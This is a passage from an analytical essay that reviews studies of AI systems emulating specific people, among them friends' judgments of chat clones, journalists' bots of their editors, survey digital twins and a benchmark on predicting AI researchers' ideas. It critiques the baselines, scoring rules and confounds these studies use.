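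However, the friends and strangers may have differed in more than how well they knew the volunteer. Friends are often of a similar age and use the same slang, so some of the gap could come from knowing how people in that circle write. A third group, friends of somebody else with a similar background, would help to separate this familiarity from knowledge of the volunteer. The paper also doesn't report whether the archive included messages between the volunteer and the seven friends. If it did, the emulations learned partly from conversations with their judges, and a friend could have recognised an old remark.

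### Fine-tuning for style, retrieval for opinions

In the friends' rankings, the combined methods did best, fine-tuning alone came next, and retrieval or memory alone did worst. Fine-tuning plus retrieval ranked above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning alone ranked above retrieval alone in 61%. All three differences were statistically significant, again assuming the comparisons were independent.

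Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each method adds. Fine-tuning teaches the model to be as brief and informal as the volunteer, which matters most in everyday chat. Retrieval and memory supply what the volunteer has said before, which matters most for opinions. A model that combines them can express the volunteer's opinions in the volunteer's style.

This is plausible, but half the prompts asked for opinions, and fine-tuning alone still beat retrieval alone overall. Style therefore seems to have counted for a great deal. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The prompt asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there and see more of the world. The judges ranked that answer best, and the others as follows:

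| Emulation | Answer, in brief | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and A-Mem | Small cities are too slow; would rather work elsewhere | 2.33 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | Probably the opportunities, since big cities offer more | 3.17 |
| Fine-tuning only | That's a tough one, both have their appeal; what about you? | 3.33 |
| Retrieval only | Envies the opportunities in big cities, though competition is intense; do you like quiet towns? | 3.50 |
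| A-Mem only | Leans toward big cities, but sometimes wants the quiet of a small town | 3.67 |

The third answer expresses no preference, yet it ranked above the last answer, which leans the same way as the volunteer. Judges gave credit to an answer that avoided the question, as they did with Dennett's question on free will. However, the differences here are small, and this is one prompt out of sixty.

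A second example is about favourite films and TV shows. The fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval version named action and fantasy, with *The Lord of the Rings* as an example, and the combined version said mostly science fiction, like *Interstellar*. The paper presents the film titles as evidence that retrieval grounds answers in the volunteer's history. But fantasy and science fiction are different tastes, and the paper doesn't give the volunteer's own answer, so a reader can't tell which emulation was right. Naming a film can make an answer seem better informed without making it more accurate.

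The automatic scores don't settle the matter either, because they measure how many words a machine answer shares with the real one. Answers from the version with A-Mem but no fine-tuning contained 36% of the words in the real answers, compared with 16% for the version with both. The researchers take a high figure as a sign that memory grounds the answers in the volunteer's past. But longer answers contain more of the words in any given text, and the versions without fine-tuning appear to have written longer answers. Agreement on opinions needs a direct check, such as having someone record which option each answer favours and then comparing them.

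### Were the answers already in the archive?

According to the paper's definition of the task, the volunteer produced an answer to each prompt. This suggests that the volunteer answered the questions for the experiment, as Dennett did, and that the answers weren't old replies from the archive. But the paper doesn't give the date of the answers or of the last message, and it doesn't describe removing messages on the same topics as the prompts.

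An emulation could have copied the real answers if they had been in its fine-tuning data. This probably didn't happen often, since the best emulation scored only 0.12 on BLEU-2, a measure of shared words and word pairs on which an exact copy scores 1.

A more likely problem is that the volunteer had already told a friend the same opinion in other words. Retrieval could then find the old remark, and the emulation would only need to rephrase it. So retrieval's advantage on opinions is the finding most likely to disappear on a topic the volunteer had never discussed. The finding on style should hold up better, because people tend to keep their usual message length and phrasing when the subject changes.

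To find out, the researchers could label each opinion prompt by whether the archive contains the volunteer's view on that topic, then compare the friends' rankings for the two sets. With only thirty opinion prompts, the comparison would be rough, but it would need no new answers from the volunteer.

Another weakness is that the emulation can't answer some of the everyday prompts from old messages. For example, old messages don't show what news the volunteer saw this week, so the emulation has to make something up. A friend who ranks the invented answer highly is judging only how much it sounds like the volunteer.

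The study also had no generic model for comparison, since all five emulations used the volunteer's messages in some way. Giving plain Qwen2.5-7B the short profile that the strangers received would have provided this baseline and shown how often the friends would choose a response based only on a stereotype.

The researchers also varied how much message history the best emulation received, from only the latest year to all ten years. Its word-overlap scores rose until about eight years, then levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that very old messages bring in outdated habits. That may be so, but each extra year adds more messages as well as older ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of age. Comparing equally large samples from the early and late years would help separate them. Friends didn't judge these versions, so we don't know whether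 they would have noticed any difference.

### Journalists who cloned their colleagues

Two journalists ran informal tests in 2026 with much stronger models, and both used their emulations for real work. Kate Taylor of WIRED wanted to try out pitches and messages on emulations of her editors before approaching the editors themselves. The French site menow.fr reports that she used Google's Gemini to build "Brian Bot" and "Sophie Bot", which emulate Brian Barrett and Sophie Kleeman.

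Brian Bot used public information such as podcast transcripts, because Taylor didn't want to hand over internal exchanges and emails. It could help her choose between headlines but was worse at suggesting stories, and it exaggerated some of Barrett's traits. For Sophie Bot, Taylor supplied about a month of workplace messages from Slack, with sensitive material removed, and later added an archive of Kleeman's posts on X. Some of Sophie Bot's messages fooled several of Kleeman's friends and colleagues, and Kleeman mistook one of its texts for her own.

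The same bot invented an executive and repeated Kleeman's habits of speech so constantly that they became a caricature. Adding more data didn't fix this. After Taylor had added material, she asked the bot to pick out the interesting passages in a new interview, and it sometimes returned material from old articles instead. An emulation can't give its subject's view of a new text if it draws on old articles instead of that text.

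Kleeman's mistake would mean more if we knew how often she fails to recognise her own writing. People forget what they have written, especially short messages. A proper test would mix the bot's texts with genuine ones and count how often the judge mistakes each for the other. It also matters whether the judge sees a genuine text alongside the imitation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) points out that a judge who sees only one must rely on a mental model of how people behave instead of comparing the two directly. Showing both makes the test harder for the machine, and Guo and colleagues did so for every prompt. The French report doesn't specify which arrangement Taylor used.

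Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes a similar experiment at a technology newsletter. A reporter used Claude Fable 5 to emulate the newsletter's editor, Casey Newton, from nearly six years of posts, every edit he had made to the reporter's articles, and almost a year of team chat. The reporter estimated that about 70% of the bot's comments on drafts missed the point, compared with about 5% of Newton's. In one case, the bot objected to calling an angry social media post a "dunk".

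The bot did better as a columnist. Newton accepted its first pitch, and it wrote what the reporter considered a pretty good column on the White House's unpublished framework for releasing AI models. The news was recent, but the subject wasn't new to the archive, since the bot's conclusion updated a position from an earlier column. The article doesn't compare the bot's column with one Newton wrote independently, so the column's quality doesn't show that he would have reached the same conclusion.

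The 70% figure is more useful than an anecdote about someone being fooled, because the reporter judged what the comments contributed to real drafts. But it measures helpfulness, and an unhelpful comment can still be one that Newton would have made. The reporter also knew which comments came from the bot. To measure resemblance, Newton and the bot would have to edit the same drafts separately, and someone else would count how often they flagged the same problems.

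### What friends and colleagues can judge

Friends and colleagues know things about a person that don't appear in their published work, such as how they joke and what they really think of that work. But each friend or colleague knows only part of the person. A colleague who has seen hundreds of the person's edits may know nothing about their taste in films, and an old friend may never have heard their opinions on a technical question at work.

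Letting the judges write the questions makes better use of this knowledge, because a friend can ask about something that only the two of them know, which a fixed list of sixty prompts rarely allows. Nicky Case, who makes games and explanatory essays, described a small experiment of this kind on the blog ncase in 2025. Friends sent open-ended personal questions. Case answered each one, and so did a Claude emulation that had only a few pages about Case. The friends then picked the answer they thought was real and stated their confidence. They picked correctly every time, though in a few instances with only 60% confidence, where a pure guess would be 50%.

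It also makes the test depend heavily on shared memories. An emulation could fail because it had no information about a holiday ten years ago, even if it predicted the person's judgments well. If the person has never discussed a question with anyone, the friend has to guess the answer too.

None of these experiments measured how good such guesses are. Turing's original game suggests a way to do so. As Wellyanto and colleagues recount, a man first tries to pass as a woman in a text exchange, and Turing asked whether a machine in his place would fool the judge as often. To test an emulation this way, a close friend could answer some of the questions as the volunteer. If the volunteer's other friends rejected the machine's answers no more often than the close friend's, the emulation would have done as well as someone who had known the volunteer for years. Comparing the close friend's answers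 with the volunteer's own would also show how far to trust friends as judges of the volunteer's opinions.

Even the person being emulated can approve an answer that turns out to be wrong. Case had Claude search files of personal notes, look up the summer's films, and write what Case might text a friend about them. Case thought the style was only about 75% right, but the message seemed to reflect how Case would think and feel. Case then saw one of the films, *28 Years Later*, gave it three out of five, and concluded that Claude had predicted badly. This was only one film, but the method is good because the emulation made its prediction before Case had an opinion to look up. Case proposed doing the same with past events, by removing all memories after a chosen date and asking the emulation what Case would do in situations Case faced later.

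## Digital twins of survey respondents, compared with a model told nothing about them

Neither the Dennett experiment nor the study of private messages included a comparison with a generic model. Survey researchers have made this comparison on a large scale, because multiple-choice answers are easy to collect and score.

Two of these studies seem to disagree about how much personal material helps. In one, a model given several hundred answers from each participant did barely better than the generic model. In the other, adding an interview raised the score on one test from 40% to 63%. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how close the personal material was to the topic of the test.

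### Nineteen new studies of the same people

The larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Science Advances*), used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic choices and classic experiments on bias, and took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer. The team, mostly at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The new topics included hiring algorithms, online privacy, false news, luxury goods and people who donate to both political parties.

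Before running the studies, the researchers registered 164 outcomes, such as how willing a participant was to share a particular article. They put each person's full record into the prompt of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and asked it the new questions. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and again with no personal information. For each question, accuracy was one minus the distance between the model's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person chooses 5 on a seven-point scale and the model chooses 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

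| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The individual gain in accuracy is 0.748 − 0.734 = 0.014. As a share of the distance from the generic model's score to a perfect one, that is

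0.014 / (1 − 0.734) ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. On a seven-point scale, the average miss shrinks from 1.60 points to 1.51. Demographic facts alone account for 0.012 of the gain, and the remaining 0.002 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37).

People's consistency with their own earlier answers is a fairer target than a perfect score. Peng and colleagues didn't retest people on the new questions, but an earlier test on Twin-2K-500 gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. Emulations in that test scored about 0.72, which was 88% of what people scored against their own earlier answers, so the ceiling was about 0.82. If the same ceiling applied to the new studies, the full record would have closed about a sixth of the distance from the model told nothing to the ceiling, compared with 5% of the distance to a perfect score. Demographics would still account for most of that improvement.

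### Why 0.748 sounds better than it is

This way of scoring gives a lot of credit for wrong answers. If people's answers were spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would miss by 25 on average and score 0.75, slightly above the emulations' actual score. Real answers are rarely spread so evenly, but a model can still score well by answering near the middle whenever few people choose the extremes.

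Correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers also had emulations that gave higher answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Given their full records, it might answer 3 and 5, which is equally accurate because it still misses each by one point, but puts the two people in the right order.

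Something close to this happened in one of the 19 studies, which asked participants how much they felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Correlation is the better measure for predicting which of two customers is more likely to buy a product, because only their order matters. Predicting what a particular person would answer requires accuracy, since an emulation can rank a thousand people correctly and still get every one of their answers wrong. However, accuracy also rewards an emulation for giving safe answers close to the average.

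Even for ranking people, a correlation of 0.197 is low. If the answers followed a normal distribution, an emulation with this correlation would put a random pair of people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone and 50% for a coin toss. The generic model was told nothing about the participants, but it still had a correlation of 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

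### How much could anyone have predicted?

A weak result could mean that the language model used the personal record badly, or that the record contained little useful information. Peng and colleagues checked this by training XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, on the same records. XGBoost had an advantage over the emulations because it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when trained on 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The emulations did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants.

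So a good part of the problem was in the records. Scores on personality tests and answers to puzzles about money don't reveal much about a person's views on topics such as targeted advertising. The result is therefore less discouraging for emulations of people who have published a great deal, because their archives may contain much more evidence of how they would judge a new question.

Changing the model made little difference. The researchers also tried GPT-5, several Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero did best overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. All these models are at least a generation old, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole test with current ones.

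### Emulations that resemble each other

On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the emulations' answers varied less than the people's. In an extreme case, nearly every emulation answered that the participant's father had only finished high school.

We should expect even good guesses to vary less than people's real answers. If the available information correlates with the answers at only 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary just a fifth as much as the answers do. A model that has little information about someone should therefore guess close to the average. But people often give answers far from the average, and an emulation of an unusual thinker that stayed close to it would leave out the opinions that made the person worth consulting.

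Caution is only part of the explanation. The full record moved the emulations' answers away from the generic model's by 17.5% of the scale on average, but brought them closer to the person's by only 1.4%. Part of that movement was random, since the model's answers vary from run to run, but much of the rest must have gone in the wrong direction or too far. The emulations were also closer to the versions built from demographics alone (13.2% of the scale apart) than to the people they represented (25.2%). Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping.

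A newer model had the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested digital twins built with Claude Opus 4.6 and extended profiles of the respondents. Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages differed from those in real surveys by an average of 12 points. In one example from Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of American adults.

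These results compare whole populations, but they also limit how accurate the individual twins can have been. If each twin represents one respondent and we ignore survey weights, at least 56% of the twins must have answered the question about China differently from the person they represent.

Shared errors also reduce the value of asking many emulations at once. In the Columbia study, the emulations' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. According to Peng and colleagues, asking ten people would give an about equally good estimate of the human average. Adding more emulations wouldn't help much, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Twenty emulated researchers built on one model could have the same weakness, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that the real researchers would agree.

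### Whose opinions are they?

The shared errors often had a consistent direction. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the emulations' answers showed more trust in others, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, less concern about online tracking and more knowledge of fees and surcharges. The emulations also chose the textbook answer too often on questions about handling data. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The study can't show where these tendencies come from, but the underlying model is the likely source.

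The clearest sign of its influence comes from two experiments on default effects, the tendency to stay with the option that applies if one does nothing. In an organ donation experiment modeled on a famous 2003 study, the emulations showed a strong default effect, but the participants showed none. In a less familiar experiment about green energy, the participants showed the effect and the emulations didn't. The model seems to have reproduced the published literature instead of these participants' behavior.

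### Interviews about three policies

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark accepted for the 2026 EMNLP conference, used much more specific material. A chatbot interviewed people about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras or upzoning (allowing taller apartment buildings in a neighbourhood), asking for their reasons and following up on their answers. In a questionnaire, participants also rated their support for the policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 54 of more than 120 participants after removing those with short, repetitive or otherwise unusable interviews.

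The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the model infers a person's current belief from their interview, such as whether they think better technology would make cameras more acceptable. In the second, it predicts how the person would rate the policy and the reasons if the situation changed, for example if the authorities deleted camera footage after 48 hours, or if rents fell by 10 to 15% after upzoning.

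Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had the best score on current beliefs, 77.56%, when the researchers added retrieval to the full interview. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on changed situations, 68.61%. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 84.84% of the time on current beliefs and 85.66% on changed situations.

These self-consistency ceilings come from only 13 people, but the gap on changed situations is too large to be explained by the small sample. The 95% interval for Claude's score there is 64.4 to 72.7%, while the interval for people's own retests starts at 80.9%. The intervals overlap on current beliefs.

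To measure what the interviews contributed, Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o with only the person's demographic background, then with the interview and survey answers as well. Its score on changed situations rose from 39.83% to 63.11%. The normalised gain is

(63.11 − 39.83) / (85.66 − 39.83) ≈ 0.51

so the personal material closed about half the distance between the demographic baseline and the person's own consistency. On current beliefs, GPT-4o rose from 58.49% to 74.66%, which closed 61%.

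### A baseline worse than guessing

Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. On changed situations, GPT-4o with the demographic facts scored below random guessing's 43.12%.

The likely reason is the scoring rule, which counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. A cautious answer of 3 out of 5 is never more than two points off, but it gets no credit if the person chose 1 or 5. Without the interviews, GPT-4o did in fact have a smaller average error than random guessing, at 1.70 points against 1.88. The rule is generous in other cases, since only 24.71% of GPT-4o's predictions were exactly right even with the full material.

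Average error avoids this all-or-nothing scoring. The full material reduced GPT-4o's average error from 1.70 to 1.29 points. The error for people's own retests was 0.68, so the normalised gain by this measure is 0.40.

A tougher baseline is the most common answer among all participants, which Li and colleagues score at 58.18%. GPT-4o's normalised gain falls to 0.18 when measured against it. But this baseline is doubtful, because the paper reports its average error as 2.54 on a five-point scale. If 58% of the answers were within one point and the rest were wrong by the maximum of four, the average error would be at most about 2.25.

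The paper also doesn't compare the model's predictions with a repeat of the person's earlier ratings. The model's task is to predict the new ratings from the old ones. Someone who rated privacy 4 out of 5 before hearing about the 48-hour rule will often rate it 4 or 5 afterwards, so copying the old rating could score well without any understanding of the person.

The errors suggest that the models leaned towards the old ratings. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a person's opinion would change only 49% of the time, although when it correctly predicted a change, it usually got the direction right. An emulation with this tendency would be least reliable on questions where a new fact should change the person's mind.

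### More interview rounds

A longer interview didn't reliably improve the predictions. Going from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On changed situations, the score never moved by more than one point. The full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 participants on each topic.

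Which answers the model had mattered more. People tend to give their main reasons early. In a test on the camera interviews, removing the first seven answers made the predictions much worse, but replacing everything after them with small talk about the weather did no harm.

Participants also repeat their opinions. In one interview that Li and colleagues print in full, a participant repeatedly cites crime as a reason to oppose upzoning. Asked directly whether crime affects support for the policy, the participant replies, "That's what I've been talking about this entire conversation". The researchers hid the answers they wanted the model to infer, but the participant's other answers would still have revealed an opinion like this one.

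### The same person on another topic

The most useful experiment in the paper for judging emulations gave the model an interview on the wrong topic. It might, for example, read what someone said about cameras and then predict the same person's answers about upzoning. The researchers also ran an other-person control, with somebody else's interview on the right topic. GPT-4o's results on changed situations were as follows:

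| Material in the prompt | Predictions scored as correct | Average error, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic background only | 39.8% | 1.70 |
| Another person's interview, same topic | 39.3% | 1.93 |
| The person's own interview, different topic | 44.6% | 1.62 |
| The person's own interview, same topic | 63.1% | 1.29 |

Giving the model another person's interview didn't help, so the gain from a same-topic interview depended on whose interview it was. But about four-fifths of that gain disappeared when the interview was on a different topic. On current beliefs, GPT-4o lost almost all of its gain, scoring 58.56% with an interview on a different topic and 58.49% with no interview. Qwen2.5-32B kept less than a twentieth of its gain on changed situations and about a fifth on current beliefs.

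Averages may hide large differences between people. Li and colleagues report separate results for four participants they considered representative. For one, an interview on a different topic raised GPT-4o's score on changed situations from 39% to 84%, compared with 92% when the interview was on the right topic. For another, the score was 30% with or without the different-topic interview. Four people are too few to show what makes someone predictable.

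The researchers also describe a participant whose values do seem to carry over between topics. This person fears that upzoning will bring crime, welcomes cameras because they prevent it, and objects to redistribution in both housing and healthcare. Yet they also want the government involved in as little as possible, except when the police use cameras. The upzoning interview alone would show both the fear of crime and the dislike of government, but a model given only that interview would still have to predict which matters more to this person when the subject is cameras.

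### Why the two studies disagree

The different scoring scales explain only part of the disagreement. Converted to the Columbia scale, GPT-4o's accuracy on changed situations rises from 0.575 with demographics to 0.678 with the interview and survey answers. This gain of 0.10 is about fifty times the 0.002 gain from adding the full record to demographics in the Columbia study.

The baselines also differ. Despite its name, the "no context" model in Li and colleagues' paper was given the person's demographics, so its counterpart in the Columbia study is the version given 14 facts, not the one given none. Using the model given no facts as the baseline would raise the Columbia gain from 0.002 to 0.014, still far below 0.10.

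A third study helps to test the other explanations. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the emulations Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews scored 0.83 relative to people's own consistency on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. Those interviews were about people's lives in general, but they stated or hinted at the answers to about half of the scored items. Putting the results side by side gives a rough pattern:

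| Personal material and test | Share of the distance from demographics to self-consistency closed |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: interview on the same policy | 40 to 51% |
| Park and colleagues: life interview, partly overlapping with the survey | 35% |
| Li and colleagues: interview on a different policy | 8 to 10% |
| Peng and colleagues: psychological and economic questions, then new studies | about 3%, using the ceiling of 0.82 |

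The two ranges depend on whether one uses average error or the share of predictions scored as correct. The studies used different models, people and scales, so the exact percentages aren't comparable, but they fall as the personal material gets further from the test. Interviews may also be better than questionnaires because they contain reasons, which could explain why the interview on a different policy still did slightly better than the Columbia records. But the same kind of interview lost most of its value when the topic changed, so format can't be the main explanation.

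A direct test would interview the Columbia participants about half of the 19 subjects and compare how well the emulations do on each half. Until somebody does this, results from one kind of question are weak evidence about others. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a newer system, built on Twin-2K-500, on 30 new respondents and 20 new products. It rightly claims only that the system transfers within the pricing task.

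### From survey answers to essays

These results could be too pessimistic about emulating authors. Many survey participants answer quickly and have never thought about the question before, whereas a researcher or essayist has often spent years working out a position and has written far more than any interview transcript contains. That writing probably covers several neighbouring topics, so a new question is seldom as far from it as a question about luxury goods is from a personality test.

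In other respects, surveys are much easier than writing. The questionnaire supplies the possible answers, and an emulation gets partial credit for choosing one close to the person's own. An essay writer has no such list and has to decide which considerations matter before weighing them. Li and colleagues measured a small part of this by having the models predict how people would rate each reason. Every system predicted these ratings less accurately than overall support for the policy, even though the researchers had supplied the reasons.

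The Columbia study included a little free writing, in which participants and their emulations each wrote about a recent event that had made them feel grateful or out of control. Each person's text was more similar in content to their own emulation's text than to a randomly chosen emulation's. The personal record therefore affected what the emulation wrote as well as its survey answers. But people's work, family and religion shape the events they write about, so an emulation's text can resemble the person's life without containing an argument the person would have made.

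## Models of 217 AI researchers, tested on each researcher's newest topic

In the policy interviews, models lost most of the benefit of knowing a person when the topic changed. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China ran a similar test on research papers, where models had to propose an approach instead of choosing a rating. They gave models a problem from each researcher's most recent topic, with or without that researcher's papers on earlier topics, and compared the proposals with what the researcher had published.

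Models matched the published work better when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given papers by another researcher chosen at random. But none of the 19 models did better with the researcher's earlier papers than with no papers. The paper presents the first result as evidence that models can imitate individuals, and doesn't discuss the second.

### Dividing a career by topic

The benchmark covers 217 prominent AI researchers and 3,422 papers. Gu and colleagues kept only each researcher's first-author papers. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work. The main results come from 100 of the researchers. Ten senior PhD students sorted those researchers' 1,875 papers by hand, and software sorted the rest.

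The students grouped each researcher's papers by topic, using titles and abstracts. Each group needed at least three papers, and each researcher needed at least two groups. The students left out papers that fitted no group. In the automatic version, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano summarises each paper's topic, and a second program turns the summary into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers. A standard algorithm called K-means then groups papers whose numbers are similar. One person and two language models checked the automatic groups for 30 researchers, and all three accepted them in 21 cases.

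The group with the latest average publication date served as the test, and the other groups were used to build the researcher's model. Researchers had 2.3 groups on average and at least two each, so at least 70% had exactly two. For most researchers, the benchmark therefore tests a single move from one topic to another.

Sorting groups by average date is less strict than a temporal holdout. Suppose a researcher published on parsing in 2015, 2017 and 2022, and on translation in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The averages are 2018 and 2019, so translation becomes the test topic, and the model may read the 2022 parsing paper, which is newer than any of the test papers. The test group's average date was typically only about two years later, so such overlaps could easily occur.

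Topics also overlap. In one example from the paper's appendix, the test paper and an earlier paper are in different groups, but both are about teaching. The test paper is about whether a strong language model can teach a weaker one, and the earlier paper is about grading students' answers in tutoring software.

Gu and colleagues measured the distance between each researcher's average earlier paper and average test paper, and for most researchers it was between 0.7 and 0.9. If they scaled the averages to length one, as the description suggests, this corresponds to a similarity of about 0.6 to 0.75, where 1 means the same topic. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated AI papers are, and a test paper could still be very close to an earlier one even if the averages are not.

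*Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* proposes a way to choose dissimilar topics from data that has many. It picks topics one at a time. For each remaining topic, it multiplies the average similarity to the topics already chosen by the highest, then picks the topic with the lowest result. In the fan-fiction data, the closest pair of training and test topics then had a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.97 under random selection. A program built to rely on topic words scored 0.852 instead of 0.874. The method works by leaving topics out, so it can't be used for a researcher with only two, but Gu and colleagues could still check whether earlier papers help less when a researcher's two topics are further apart.

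### What the model sees of the test paper

The students copied four passages from each paper's introduction. The background describes what people already know about the problem, the motivation explains what is missing, the approach gives the general idea, and the solution describes how the researchers carried it out.

According to the prompts in the appendix, the model receives the test paper's background word for word and writes only the approach and the solution. Because the model doesn't have to find the problem, the benchmark doesn't test how it chooses problems, which is a large part of what makes a researcher worth emulating.

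When the prompt includes history, it contains passages from two papers, described as past work for inspiration. The model isn't told that these papers share an author with the hidden answer, or asked to answer as that author. It is described only as "a brilliant researcher trying to solve a new challenge". The standard test therefore measures whether passages from two of a researcher's old papers bring a model's answer closer to that researcher's later idea. A model might do better if it were told whom to imitate.

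GPT-5-nano then scores the proposal from 1 to 5 for similarity to the published one. A 3 means the general problem is right but the method differs considerably, a 4 means the core idea matches, and a 5 means the technical essence is identical. Because the prompt supplies the background, a model can get the problem right and score around 3 by doing little more than reading it.

### Scores with five kinds of history

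Gu and colleagues ran each model under five conditions. It received no history, two papers by randomly chosen other researchers, two of the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, two of the researcher's other papers on the test topic, or the test paper's real motivation, including its core idea. The similarity scores for the four main models were as follows:

| History in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
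|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Other researchers' papers | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| Own papers, earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| Own papers, test topic | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.72 |
| The real motivation | 3.63 | 3.83 | 3.86 | 3.99 |

Against the other-person control, the researcher's earlier papers raise the score by 0.13 to 0.19. Against the generic model, they lower it by 0.02 to 0.09. The two comparisons are linked by simple arithmetic:

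S(own) − S(none) = [S(own) − S(other)] + [S(other) − S(none)]

For GPT-5.1 this is 0.13 − 0.15 = −0.02. The researcher's own papers beat other people's mainly because other people's papers do harm.

The choice of baseline makes an even bigger difference when the result is stated as a fraction. Take GPT-5.1's score with the real motivation, 3.99, as the ceiling. Measured from the other-person control, the earlier papers close 26% of the gap:

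(3.62 − 3.49) / (3.99 − 3.49) = 0.26

Measured from the generic model, they move it slightly backwards:

(3.62 − 3.64) / (3.99 − 3.64) ≈ −0.06

The paper reports no margins of error for these scores. Test papers by the same researcher aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 100 researchers than to the number of papers. If the difference between two conditions had a standard deviation of half a point across researchers, the 95% confidence interval for its average would be about ±0.1. The advantage over the control would then be distinguishable from zero, but the loss to the generic model would not.

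All 19 models scored higher when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given other people's. But 18 of them scored lower with the researcher's papers than with no history, and one, GPT-3.5, scored the same. This is weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be, because the models worked on the same papers and had the same judge. I would be cautious about saying that the earlier papers hurt, but there is no sign that they helped compared with no history.

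### Which other person?

The advantage over the control may come from the subject of the papers rather than anything personal to the researcher. A researcher's own earlier papers are usually closer to the test topic than the control papers, which came from researchers across AI. A model given a problem about language could therefore receive two control papers on computer vision or bioinformatics. Separating the effect of the person from that of the subject would require control papers by somebody else that are just as close to the test topic.

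How well a model predicts a person's research taste can depend heavily on whose ratings it was trained on. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate scoring model on each rater's ratings, then tested how often each model predicted which of two new ideas a rater would prefer. For the second PhD researcher, the model trained on that researcher's own ratings was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings and 45.8% for the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's.

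So using the right person's ratings gains about 5 points over one control and 34 over the other. For the first PhD researcher, the gains are 2 and 22 points. Part of the larger gains may come from the literature review that the models trained on machine ratings also received. The smaller gains are better estimates of what is individual about each researcher's taste. Even these might shrink on a new subject, because the team held out requests for ideas rather than topics.

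Baseline names can also mislead. The "non-personalized" baseline in *LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for personalised long texts, draws material at random from all users' collections, so it is closer to an other-person control than to a generic model. If strangers' texts lower the score in *LongLaMP*, as they did in the Harbin benchmark, a gain over this baseline overstates the value of personalising.

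Using the researcher's other papers on the test topic did beat the generic model, by 0.08 to 0.22. But the benchmark has no condition that uses someone else's papers on that topic, so the gain may come entirely from the subject matter. Researchers also write papers in series, and a sequel can describe most of the previous paper's method.

### Why old papers can lower the score

The example about teaching weaker models shows how a researcher's earlier papers can mislead a model. In the published paper, the stronger model predicts whether an explanation would change the weaker model's answer, and uses its limited number of explanations where they should help most. Qwen3 received the researcher's earlier papers on grading short answers and on how well models handle words such as "and" and "or". It proposed building on the second paper's dataset of sentences with conjunctions, reusing that paper's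 training method, and combining word-level and sentence-level features as the grading paper had done. It did not propose predicting where explanations would help.

The prompt encourages this by offering the papers as inspiration. Studies of chatbots that remember their users suggest that models also rely on such material when the prompt doesn't encourage it. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models attended more to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), three models answered factual questions less accurately as the researchers added more of a user's history to the prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this reliance with memories that are related to a question but useless for answering it. For example, a model fails if it brings up the user's enjoyable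 meals in Paris when answering a purely historical question.

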